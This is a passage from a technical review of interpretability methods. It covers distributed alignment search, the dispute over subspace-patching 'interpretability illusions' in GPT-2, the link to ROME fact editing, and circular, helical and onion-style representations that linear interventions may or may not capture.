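The last argument is that a rotation is too simple to compute the task itself, so a high IIA must reflect something in the network. In the AND network, the rotation has one adjustable number, the angle. In general, choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional state takes $k(d - k)$ numbers. Alpaca's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so choosing a subspace with 5–10% as many dimensions takes roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million numbers. The full rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, but most of the freedom in choosing them doesn't affect the patch.

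With a million adjustable numbers, DAS could easily overfit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by running it on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on hierarchical equality. In small networks, IIA also stayed at chance. It rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger layer contains more random structure for DAS to search. They concluded that DAS can't construct entirely new behavior from random structure, but the rise in IIA shows that this protection against overfitting weakens as networks grow.

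Wu and colleagues repeated the check on a randomly initialized model with Alpaca's architecture. IIA reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). DAS had found directions that made the random model say "yes" or "no", but they didn't distinguish the cases where "yes" was correct from those where "no" was. It could also find directions that made the model say "dog" or "give". None of this carried over to the tests with new prices and new wording, where IIA fell to 0%. For large models, these transfer tests protect against overfitting much better than keeping the map linear does.

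Alpaca's results leave some doubt, because its best IIA was 90% although it solved the task only 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than the one it reached by itself. Sutter and colleagues also saw linear maps exceed a network's accuracy in their experiments, which they interpret as a sign that the map may partly learn the task.

A rotation could do this without computing anything complicated, because the frozen later layers carry out all the non-linear steps. The rotation only needs to pick out a subspace that separates the inputs and changes the output in the right way, and the network may not normally use that subspace.

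## Subspace patches that activate dormant pathways

A patch along one direction changes a network's output only if the base and source activations differ along that direction and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated components. The first differs between the inputs but lies in the null space of the next operation, so it can't affect the output. The second is a dormant direction, which can affect the output, but activations hardly vary along it on real inputs. When the patch is along the sum of the two, the inputs' difference along the first component also moves the activation along the dormant direction, which changes the output. DAS training does not rule out such a sum.

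Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. In January 2024, the developers of DAS accepted the algebra but replied that this was not an illusion. Much of the dispute is therefore about what it means for a network to use part of its state.

### A network with three hidden units

The simplest example is a network that copies its input, a single number $x$. It multiplies $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then reads them with the weights (0, 2, 1):

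$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also contains $x$, but its output weight is 0. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it had any other value.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. If the algorithm has one variable that stores the input, swapping it should change the output from 1 to 5. Now patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that leaves out $h_3$ altogether. The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), so

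$$v \cdot (h_s - h_b) = 4/\sqrt{2} = 2.83,$$

and the patched state is (1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the algorithm predicts. But $h_3$ still has the base's value, 1. The other 4 comes from $h_2$, which no real input ever moves away from 0.

| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
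| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect, even though the direction lies in the plane they span. Patching both units copies each value from the source, so $h_2$ stays at 0, whereas patching the direction copies only their sum and keeps their difference at its base value, so $h_2$ must change.

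Makelov and colleagues also showed that the patch is strongest when the direction gives its two parts equal weight. If the direction makes an angle $\alpha$ with the null-space part, a difference of $\delta$ between the inputs moves the state along the dormant direction by $\delta \cos\alpha \sin\alpha$. This is largest at 45°, where it equals $\delta/2$. The output weight of 2 on $h_2$ doubles this to $\delta$.

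### An MLP outside the circuit

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small solves this task. The model relies mostly on attention heads, which move information between token positions. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11, known as name movers, use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The signal reaches them through the residual stream, the running sum to which every component adds its output.

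Layer 8 also contains an MLP, which computes 3,072 activations and multiplies them by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, so the activations can vary a lot without affecting later layers. This MLP sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little to the task.

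Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained each direction on several hundred pairs of sentences to raise the score of the name that the algorithm predicts after the swap, relative to the score of the other name. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

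Their main measure uses logits, the model's scores for each possible next token before the softmax. Let $D$ be the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit, which averages about 3.3. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D}.$$

At 0% the patch has no effect, and at 100% the model assigns both names equal probability. The table also gives IIA. Every test pair differs in the order of the names, so the algorithm always predicts a changed answer, and a patch with no effect scores 0% rather than the 50% it would get on hierarchical equality. The row space contains the directions perpendicular to the null space, which are the ones that can affect the output.

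| What the patch replaces | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching all 3,072 activations of the MLP slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name, but patching a single direction in that activation space reduced it by almost half. Most of that reduction disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's null-space part, which has no effect by itself. This matches the three-unit network, except that the row-space part still had a small effect, so it was only approximately dormant.

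Removing the null-space part of the residual-stream direction barely reduced its effect. The later attention heads together read every direction of the residual stream, which leaves no null space, so Makelov and colleagues counted only the 192 of 768 dimensions that three name mover heads read. The result therefore assumes that Wang and colleagues identified the right heads.

Other evidence for this direction doesn't involve the null space. Makelov and colleagues computed the direction in the residual stream that would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that only the heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values to the learned direction for the two name orders.

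### Tests for a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues recommend splitting a direction in an MLP into its null-space and row-space parts and making two comparisons. If the row-space part has about the same effect as the full direction, this is evidence against the illusion. If the inputs differ mostly along the null-space part, the row-space part is dormant. In GPT-2 small, sentences with different name orders separated much more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part.

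In ordinary runs, the MLP's output to the residual stream hardly depended on name order along the direction that the name movers read. After the patch, it depended strongly on name order, so the patch had made the MLP send a signal that it doesn't normally send.

Alternatively, the MLP may represent name order in a larger subspace that a single direction captures badly. To test this, they trained a 100-dimensional subspace, which had an FLDD of 62%. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into two parts and patched the 200-dimensional space that the parts span, which is like patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together in the small network. FLDD fell to 17% in the MLP, but the same procedure barely changed it in the residual stream (190% before and 200% after).

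Their most convincing experiment used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was about as large as the real MLP's. They trained DAS to find a direction in the random MLP's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction found in the real MLP. Since the random MLP had learned nothing about names, the direction's effect must depend on the MLP's position in the network rather than on what it computes.

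Makelov and colleagues advise researchers to run DAS in the residual stream rather than inside MLPs. At a given token position, every component adds its output to the residual stream, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch. They also advise against relying on outputs alone to validate a subspace.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find these directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Suppose the later component reads the direction $r$. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, so some direction $u$ in the MLP's activations satisfies

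$$W_{\text{out}}u = r.$$

The MLP could therefore write along $r$ even if it never does so on this task, which makes $u$ a dormant direction.

The MLP also takes the residual stream as its input, so its activations carry information about the residual stream. The experiments suggest that most of this information survives the MLP's non-linear function. Linear regression on the activations recovered the residual stream's value along randomly chosen directions with an average $R^2$ of 0.71. Makelov and colleagues also shifted the residual stream forward or backward along a random direction by 1% of its length, and a linear classifier on the MLP's activations identified which way they had shifted it 87% of the time. They argue that enough of this information remains in the null space to separate the inputs.

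This argument is partly heuristic, and they demonstrated the effect on only two tasks. But neither ingredient requires the MLP to contribute to the task, which is consistent with the result with random weights. Later work on parasite features found that the same kind of combination can produce false alignments even outside MLPs.

### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

The other task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model completed correctly, from eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP, at the last token of the subject, to make the model output the other fact's answer.

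Patching along the learned directions often changed the answer, but patching along only their row-space parts did not. Patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect on the logit difference. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add in the conference version that the difference between the two subjects' activations was closely aligned with the null-space part of the direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9) and much less with the row-space part (about 0.4).

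These patches are closely related to a method for editing facts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ to $W_{\text{out}}$. On a state $h_b$, the edit adds $(b \cdot h_b)\,a$ to the MLP's output, while a patch along $v$ adds $\big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}v$. The two are equal if

$$a = \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}v \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \cdot h_b = 1.$$

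In the three-unit network, the patch from 5 into 1 gives $a = 2.83 \times 1.41 = 4$, and $b = (1, 0, 0)$ meets the other condition. The edit changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1). This connects $h_1$, a unit that previously had no effect, to the output, so the network now outputs 5 when its input is 1.

An edit to the weights applies at every token, whereas a patch applies at one, but in GPT-2 XL the difference between their effects was negligible. Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse, closely approximating ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with an intervention on a single direction, although this intervention is slightly more general than a patch. The intervention almost completely stopped working when they removed the null-space part.

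This helps to explain a puzzle from Hase and colleagues, who found in 2023 that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. An edit that activates a dormant pathway can work without changing the stored fact. Such an edit still serves its purpose, which is to change the model. The illusion is concluding from its success that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### Problems with the null-space test

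Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the null-space test to $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. The null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1) contains every direction perpendicular to them, so $h_3$ splits into

$$(0, 0, 1) = \underbrace{(0, -0.4, 0.8)}_{\text{null space}} + \underbrace{(0, 0.4, 0.2)}_{\text{row space}}.$$

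Patching from 5 into 1 along the row-space part gives an output of 1.8, while patching $h_3$ itself gives 5. The unit loses 80% of its effect, so the test classifies it as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code rescales each part to length 1, which would make the loss even larger. The claim about the loss is wrong, because with the row-space part rescaled to $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, the patch gives exactly 5. But the suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same rescaled row-space part, so it also gives 5. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction's row-space part gives 2.6, which makes it look more genuine than $h_3$, so neither version of the test can identify the right unit in this network.

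The general reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that real inputs also cause variation that later layers ignore, so a direction that follows the natural variation will usually have a part in the null space. In the small network, every real state is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and the variation in $h_1$ never reaches the output. Patching along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ reproduces the source state exactly, but the patched output falls from 5 to 1.4 if we keep only the direction's row-space part without rescaling.

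This is a good objection to treating the null-space test as a definition, but a weaker one to the result in GPT-2 small. The three-unit network has a single output, so its row space contains only one direction and all row-space parts are parallel. In GPT-2 small, the row space of $W_{\text{out}}$ has 768 dimensions, so different directions can have very different row-space parts. Makelov and colleagues also had evidence from the random MLP, which Wu and colleagues don't discuss.

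### Is the effect large enough to mislead anyone?

Wu and colleagues also doubted that the experiments had found an illusion that would fool a careful researcher. The direction in the MLP had an IIA of 4.2%, on a task that the model gets right about 92% of the time. They would interpret such a low score as a failure to find the variable. In their view, FLDD exaggerates the effect's importance because it can be large even when the model's behavior hardly changes. For example, FLDD is about 50% if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025.

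The model in that example is almost undecided before the patch, whereas GPT-2 small typically has a logit difference of 3.3. At that difference, an FLDD of 46.7% cuts the odds in favor of the right name from about 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so patching one of them may matter even if it doesn't change the answer. Patching three components with effects of this size would be enough to change it.

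Wu and colleagues' own experiments on the same task support this defense. They trained single directions on 200 pairs and tested them at seven kinds of location in GPT-2 small. IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's activations, close to the earlier results. The attention heads of layer 8 reached 48% together, but each scored 0% alone. The two most important heads, which Wang and colleagues had also identified, scored below 20% as a pair. An IIA near zero therefore doesn't show that a component contributes nothing to the task.

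The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it could overfit that pair. The corresponding algorithm is also trivial, since it only returns the source's answer. A direction that worked on new facts would be better evidence that DAS had found something like a variable. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences were new.

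Wu and colleagues also objected to drawing causal conclusions from how activations are distributed. Amnesic probing supports their point, but the comparison of inputs along the two parts was only one piece of evidence. Another was the row-space patches, which were interventions.

### A different choice of coordinates

The remaining argument concerns whether the network really ignores the suspicious direction. Wu and colleagues rewrite the three-unit network with the new coordinates $r_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $r_2 = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$:

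$$y = \sqrt{2}\,r_1 + \sqrt{2}\,r_2 + h_3 = x - x + x.$$

In these coordinates, the network copies the input $x$ along $r_1$, cancels it along $r_2$ and copies it again through $h_3$. Patching $r_1$ replaces the first copy, and patching $h_3$ replaces the second. Both patches give the right output, so both are correct ways to align the variable with the network. Wu and colleagues consider this normal, because causal abstraction allows an algorithm to match a network in more than one way.

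Makelov and colleagues had already found a rotation that makes $h_3$ look like the illusion. Its coordinates are

$$z_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{-h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3}{\sqrt{6}}, \qquad z_3 = \frac{-h_1 + h_2 + h_3}{\sqrt{3}},$$

and the output is $\sqrt{2}\,z_1 + \sqrt{3}\,z_3$. On real inputs $z_3$ is always 0, so $z_1$ carries the whole signal, $z_2$ has no effect and $z_3$ is dormant. The old unit $h_3$ is now a mixture of $z_2$ and $z_3$. Patching it produces the state (1, 0, 5), where $z_3$ is 2.31, a value that no real input produces. Leaving the range of natural states therefore can't be what makes a patch illusory, and later work separates harmless departures from pernicious ones.

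Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their small network are arbitrary, but argue that real models are different because they have components. In GPT-2 small, $h_1$ and $h_2$ correspond to activations inside the MLP, and $h_3$ corresponds to the signal that bypasses it in the residual stream. A rotation that made the suspicious direction look genuine would have to mix the MLP activations with that signal. Makelov and colleagues expect such mixed descriptions to be less useful, since attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

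They also concede that the MLP might contain two subspaces that represent name order and cancel each other out. This is conceivable, since researchers have found whole attention heads with opposing effects. But the same argument would apply to every MLP between two communicating components, including one with random weights. It would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the computation and canceled their own contributions almost exactly.

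Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLPs and say the paper improved their understanding of DAS, but they would treat a well-supported example as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Both descriptions fit the facts, since the patch shows how the network would respond to an unusual state. But Makelov and colleagues have the better case in GPT-2 small if the question is which algorithm the network follows on real inputs, because the MLP doesn't normally send the signal that the patch creates.

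The 2024 conference version, whose authors include Geiger, kept the word "illusion". It says more explicitly that patching can fabricate a variable instead of locating one, and that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state, but they don't think this settles whether an effect is an illusion. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). In the three-unit network, the suspicious direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison wouldn't flag it.

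## Representations that linear interventions fail to find

Dormant pathways produce false positives, where a linear patch works for the wrong reason. Linear maps can also produce false negatives. DAS will give a low IIA for a variable that the network uses but stores in a form no linear subspace isolates. Sutter and colleagues cite studies from 2021 to 2025 as growing evidence that networks encode information non-linearly, which they take as a reason to allow non-linear alignment maps. But this literature uses "non-linear" in more than one sense, and a linear map can still isolate some of the encodings described that way.

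### What "non-linear" can mean

In the simplest encoding, a concept has one direction, and the state's position along that direction gives the concept's value. A concept can also occupy several dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the months lie on a circle. A patch then has to swap both of the circle's coordinates, but a rotation can still pick out the plane containing the circle. Researchers need a non-linear map only if no linear subspace separates the concept from everything else in the state.

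In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that an earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis had combined, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if the network represents several of them at once by adding their vectors, and represents a more intense feature by scaling up its vector. A circular feature can behave linearly even though it has more than one dimension. Olah expects most interpretability work to adapt easily to multidimensional features, but thinks features that didn't behave linearly would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

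### Circles and helices

The best-known multidimensional features are the days of the week and the months of the year. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found both arranged in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An earlier version was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After other researchers objected, Engels and colleagues added a footnote explaining that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

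"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a feature as truly multidimensional if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle meets this definition because each coordinate restricts the other. If we place the days of the week at equal angles around a circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so we need the second to tell them apart.

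If the base is Monday and the source is Wednesday, swapping only the first coordinate gives (−0.22, 0), a point near the center that corresponds to no day. Swapping both coordinates gives Wednesday exactly. DAS would therefore fail with one dimension and succeed with two, so a researcher who tried only single directions might wrongly conclude that the encoding is non-linear.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the hidden state to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as patching the whole state. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only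 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

Numbers can have a similar encoding. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a line with one or more circles. A helix with a single circle of period 10 would store the number $n$ as

$$\big(n,\; \cos(2\pi n/10),\; \sin(2\pi n/10)\big).$$

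The cosine and sine are non-linear functions of $n$, but the whole helix lies in a three-dimensional linear subspace. A patch that swaps the three coordinates of this subspace transfers the number exactly if the subspace encodes nothing else. Sutter and colleagues list the helix as evidence for non-linear encoding. The helix is a good reason not to assume that every variable has a single direction, but it doesn't show that alignment maps need to be non-linear.

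### Onion representations

A much stronger case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and then repeat them in order. The state after the last token has to contain the whole sequence, because the network cannot look back at its input.

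An obvious algorithm for this task stores the token at each position in its own variable. If each variable had its own linear subspace, the network would need a different direction for every combination of token and position, up to 270 in all. A network with 64 hidden units can't keep that many directions well apart. The smallest networks instead use the same direction for a token wherever it appears and indicate its position by the size of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

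A simplified version of their toy model shows how this works. Let token A have the vector (1, 0) and token B the vector (0, 1). The network adds the first token's vector at full size and the second token's at 0.4 times its size. This gives four possible states:

| Sequence | Hidden state | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
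| B, B | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the larger entry, subtracts that token's vector, and then does the same with what remains. From (1, 0.4) it outputs A, subtracts (1, 0) to get (0, 0.4), and outputs B. The same procedure works for longer sequences because $0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + \ldots$ is less than 1, so the later tokens can never add up to more than the first.

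No linear patch can swap the first token here. Write $D$ for the difference in the last column. The network outputs A, A if $D$ is above 1, and B, A if $D$ is between −1 and 0. All four states lie on one line, so any linear map, rotation or not, changes the base's $D$ by some fixed multiple $m$ of the difference between the source's $D$ and the base's. Take A, A as the base and consider two sources:

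- With source A, B, the first tokens already match, so the output should stay A, A. This requires $1.4 - 0.8m > 1$, so $m$ must be less than 0.5.
- With source B, A, the output should become B, A. This requires $1.4 - 2m < 0$, so $m$ must be more than 0.7.

No value of $m$ meets both conditions. Changing the first token and changing the second move the state along the same line, so a linear map can't distinguish a small change in the first from a large change in the second.

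But the right edit is simple if we know the tokens and the scales. To change the first token from A to B, we add the difference between their vectors, (−1, 1). To change the second, we add 0.4 times that difference. Starting from A, A, the first edit alone gives (0.4, 1), the state for B, A, and the second alone gives (1, 0.4), the state for A, B.

The onion's state is a sum of scaled vectors, but it is not linear in Olah's sense, because scaling a vector moves a token to a different position instead of making a feature more or less intense.

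### Testing the real networks

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) with between 48 and 1,024 hidden units. They first tried a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which coordinates belong to which position. When this failed on the smaller networks, they tried assigning a subspace to each pair of neighboring tokens. This worked for medium-sized networks but not for the smallest.

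They got the idea of the onion from looking at the networks' update gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In a large network, groups of channels close abruptly at different times, leaving each position with its own subspace. In a network with 64 units, all the channels close gradually together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale. To test the idea, they learned a vector $E$ for each token and a scale for each position $j$:

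$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ let each channel have its own scale. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the right sequence.

| Hidden units | Repeats sequence correctly | Linear, one subspace per position | Linear, one subspace per pair | Magnitude-based |
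|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The linear columns show IIA. The test with one subspace per position is harder than the others because it replaces about half of the tokens at once. The test with pairs replaces only one token, as the magnitude-based edit does, but it still fails on the smallest networks.

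The magnitude-based edit takes the old and new tokens as labels, whereas an interchange intervention would read them from the two hidden states. Csordás and colleagues show that the two are equivalent if a probe first decodes the sequence from each state. Their probe follows the onion's structure by predicting a token, subtracting its scaled vector and moving on to the next. With 64 units, it decoded 97% of sequences. A linear probe that had to predict the whole sequence at once decoded 1%, and an MLP probe decoded 4%. So a non-linear probe isn't enough by itself; it also helps to know what form the encoding takes.

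To check that the linear search hadn't missed existing subspaces, Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that don't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. These networks can't easily decode an onion representation, because they don't receive the token they would need to subtract. With 64 units, linear patches on pairs of tokens reached 95%, while the magnitude-based edit reached 41%. DAS can therefore find linear subspaces in a network this small when they exist.

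In the largest networks, shown in the last two rows of the table, the magnitude-based edit works about 95% of the time even though every position has its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can reproduce the way the gates close. If so, the success of this non-linear edit doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The case for onion representations in the smallest networks also depends on the failure of the linear patches and the pattern of the gates.

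Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode all concepts linearly. The counterexample is convincing, but an onion representation is useful only for reading a sequence in order or in reverse, because the outer layers hide the inner ones. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn anything similar.

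### Othello and the choice of variable

A linear map can also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong variable. Geiger and colleagues mention a dispute over a GPT model trained on games of Othello. Li and colleagues labeled each square as black, white or empty, and reported in 2023 that the model represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then relabeled the pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and found that the encoding was linear.

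The model represents the board state linearly, but it stores whether each piece is "mine" or "theirs" instead of its color. This makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is White. Working out color from these two facts takes the same kind of comparison as $E_1$ in hierarchical equality, which no linear readout can make. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes could make this comparison.

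Relabeling the variables can also make the onion representation fit the linear representation hypothesis, but the new variables don't give a sensible algorithm for repeating a sequence. In the two-token example, the first entry of the state linearly encodes the set of positions where A occurs. It is 1.4 for both positions, 1 for the first, 0.4 for the second and 0 for neither. The second entry does the same for B. Replacing the first entry of the state for A, B with the one for B, A gives (0.4, 0.4), which puts both tokens in the second position and nothing in the first.

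The repeat task also makes it clearer which variables the network must have. An Othello model can choose legal moves without computing a piece's color, but a network that repeats a sequence must produce the token at each position, and that information can come only from its final hidden state.

### Pretrained language models

A GRU with 64 units is very different from a language model. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to realize a causal variable non-linearly. Several studies from 2026 describe curved structures in such models, which might seem to make this statement out of date.

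Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts such as age, temperature and color as curves and surfaces. They describe these manifolds as outside the scope of the linear representation hypothesis, by which they mean the version where every concept has one direction. In their mathematical model, each manifold lies in an affine subspace, which is a linear subspace shifted away from the origin. The shift doesn't affect a patch, because a patch uses only the difference between two states. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into many single directions, tends to scatter such a manifold across many features. DAS could still swap the whole manifold if the researcher allowed enough dimensions.

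The curve matters more for steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B from one value of a concept to another, either along a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through the average state for each value. On a circle of days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about a fifth of the radius of the center. Along the curve, the model's answers moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while along the line they tended to jump between days that aren't neighbors. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces naturally. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. For people's ages, it was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the line.

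These results show that straight lines poorly approximate what lies between two values. But the straight and curved paths start and end at the same states, and an interchange intervention on the whole concept uses only those endpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted their curves inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace. They steered the model's answers directly and leave controlling intermediate variables to future work, so they have not found an algorithmic variable that linear maps miss.

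It isn't even clear that the points between two days represent anything in the model. Olah suggested that a model placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found in a similar test that "very early" moved a day's representation toward the previous day and "very late" moved it toward the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. A clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size.

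They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the state halfway along the ring toward a neighboring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model stores the time of day elsewhere. Uncertainty about the day doesn't put the state between two days on the ring either. When a sentence gave two days similar weight, the state moved from one of them toward the center of the ring.

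Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Steering along the circle changed the output smoothly at layer 28, a late layer where Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened. At layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and then switched quickly. Weekdays are discrete, so this finding may not hold for colors or temperatures. An alignment map can swap seven separate points as easily as a continuous circle, as long as the points lie in their own subspace.

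DAS experiments by Feucht and colleagues on calendar questions and addition provide the most direct evidence on intermediate variables. Just before the MLP in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, linear subspaces isolated both the starting month and the number of months to add, with IIA above 95%. Eight dimensions were enough for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. After that MLP, a subspace for the answer reached 100% IIA.

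The model did the addition at layer 18, where the sum lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than on the circle of months. These periods suit ordinary decimal numbers. Probes found the circle of months at the word for the starting month, but at the final token they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. A researcher who assumed that the model adds months by moving around the circle of months would have had the wrong algorithm, even though both kinds of circle lie in linear subspaces.

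*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible exception, in which a learned non-linear intervention changed pretrained models' behavior much more than a linear version did. However, a more flexible edit can change behavior more effectively without revealing how the model stores a variable, as happened with the onion edits on large GRUs.

None of these studies clearly contradicts what Geiger and colleagues wrote, but this is weak evidence for their claim, since most searches for causal variables use linear methods. Csordás and colleagues found the onion representation only after linear methods had failed on a task simple enough for them to know which variables the network had to represent. They point out that large language models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, and so may face the same pressure that produced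 onion representations in the smallest GRUs.

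## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

In July 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task passes the causal abstraction test for practically every algorithm that solves the same task. One reason to allow non-linear maps is that linear maps may miss some of a network's variables, but allowing them without another restriction makes the test trivial.

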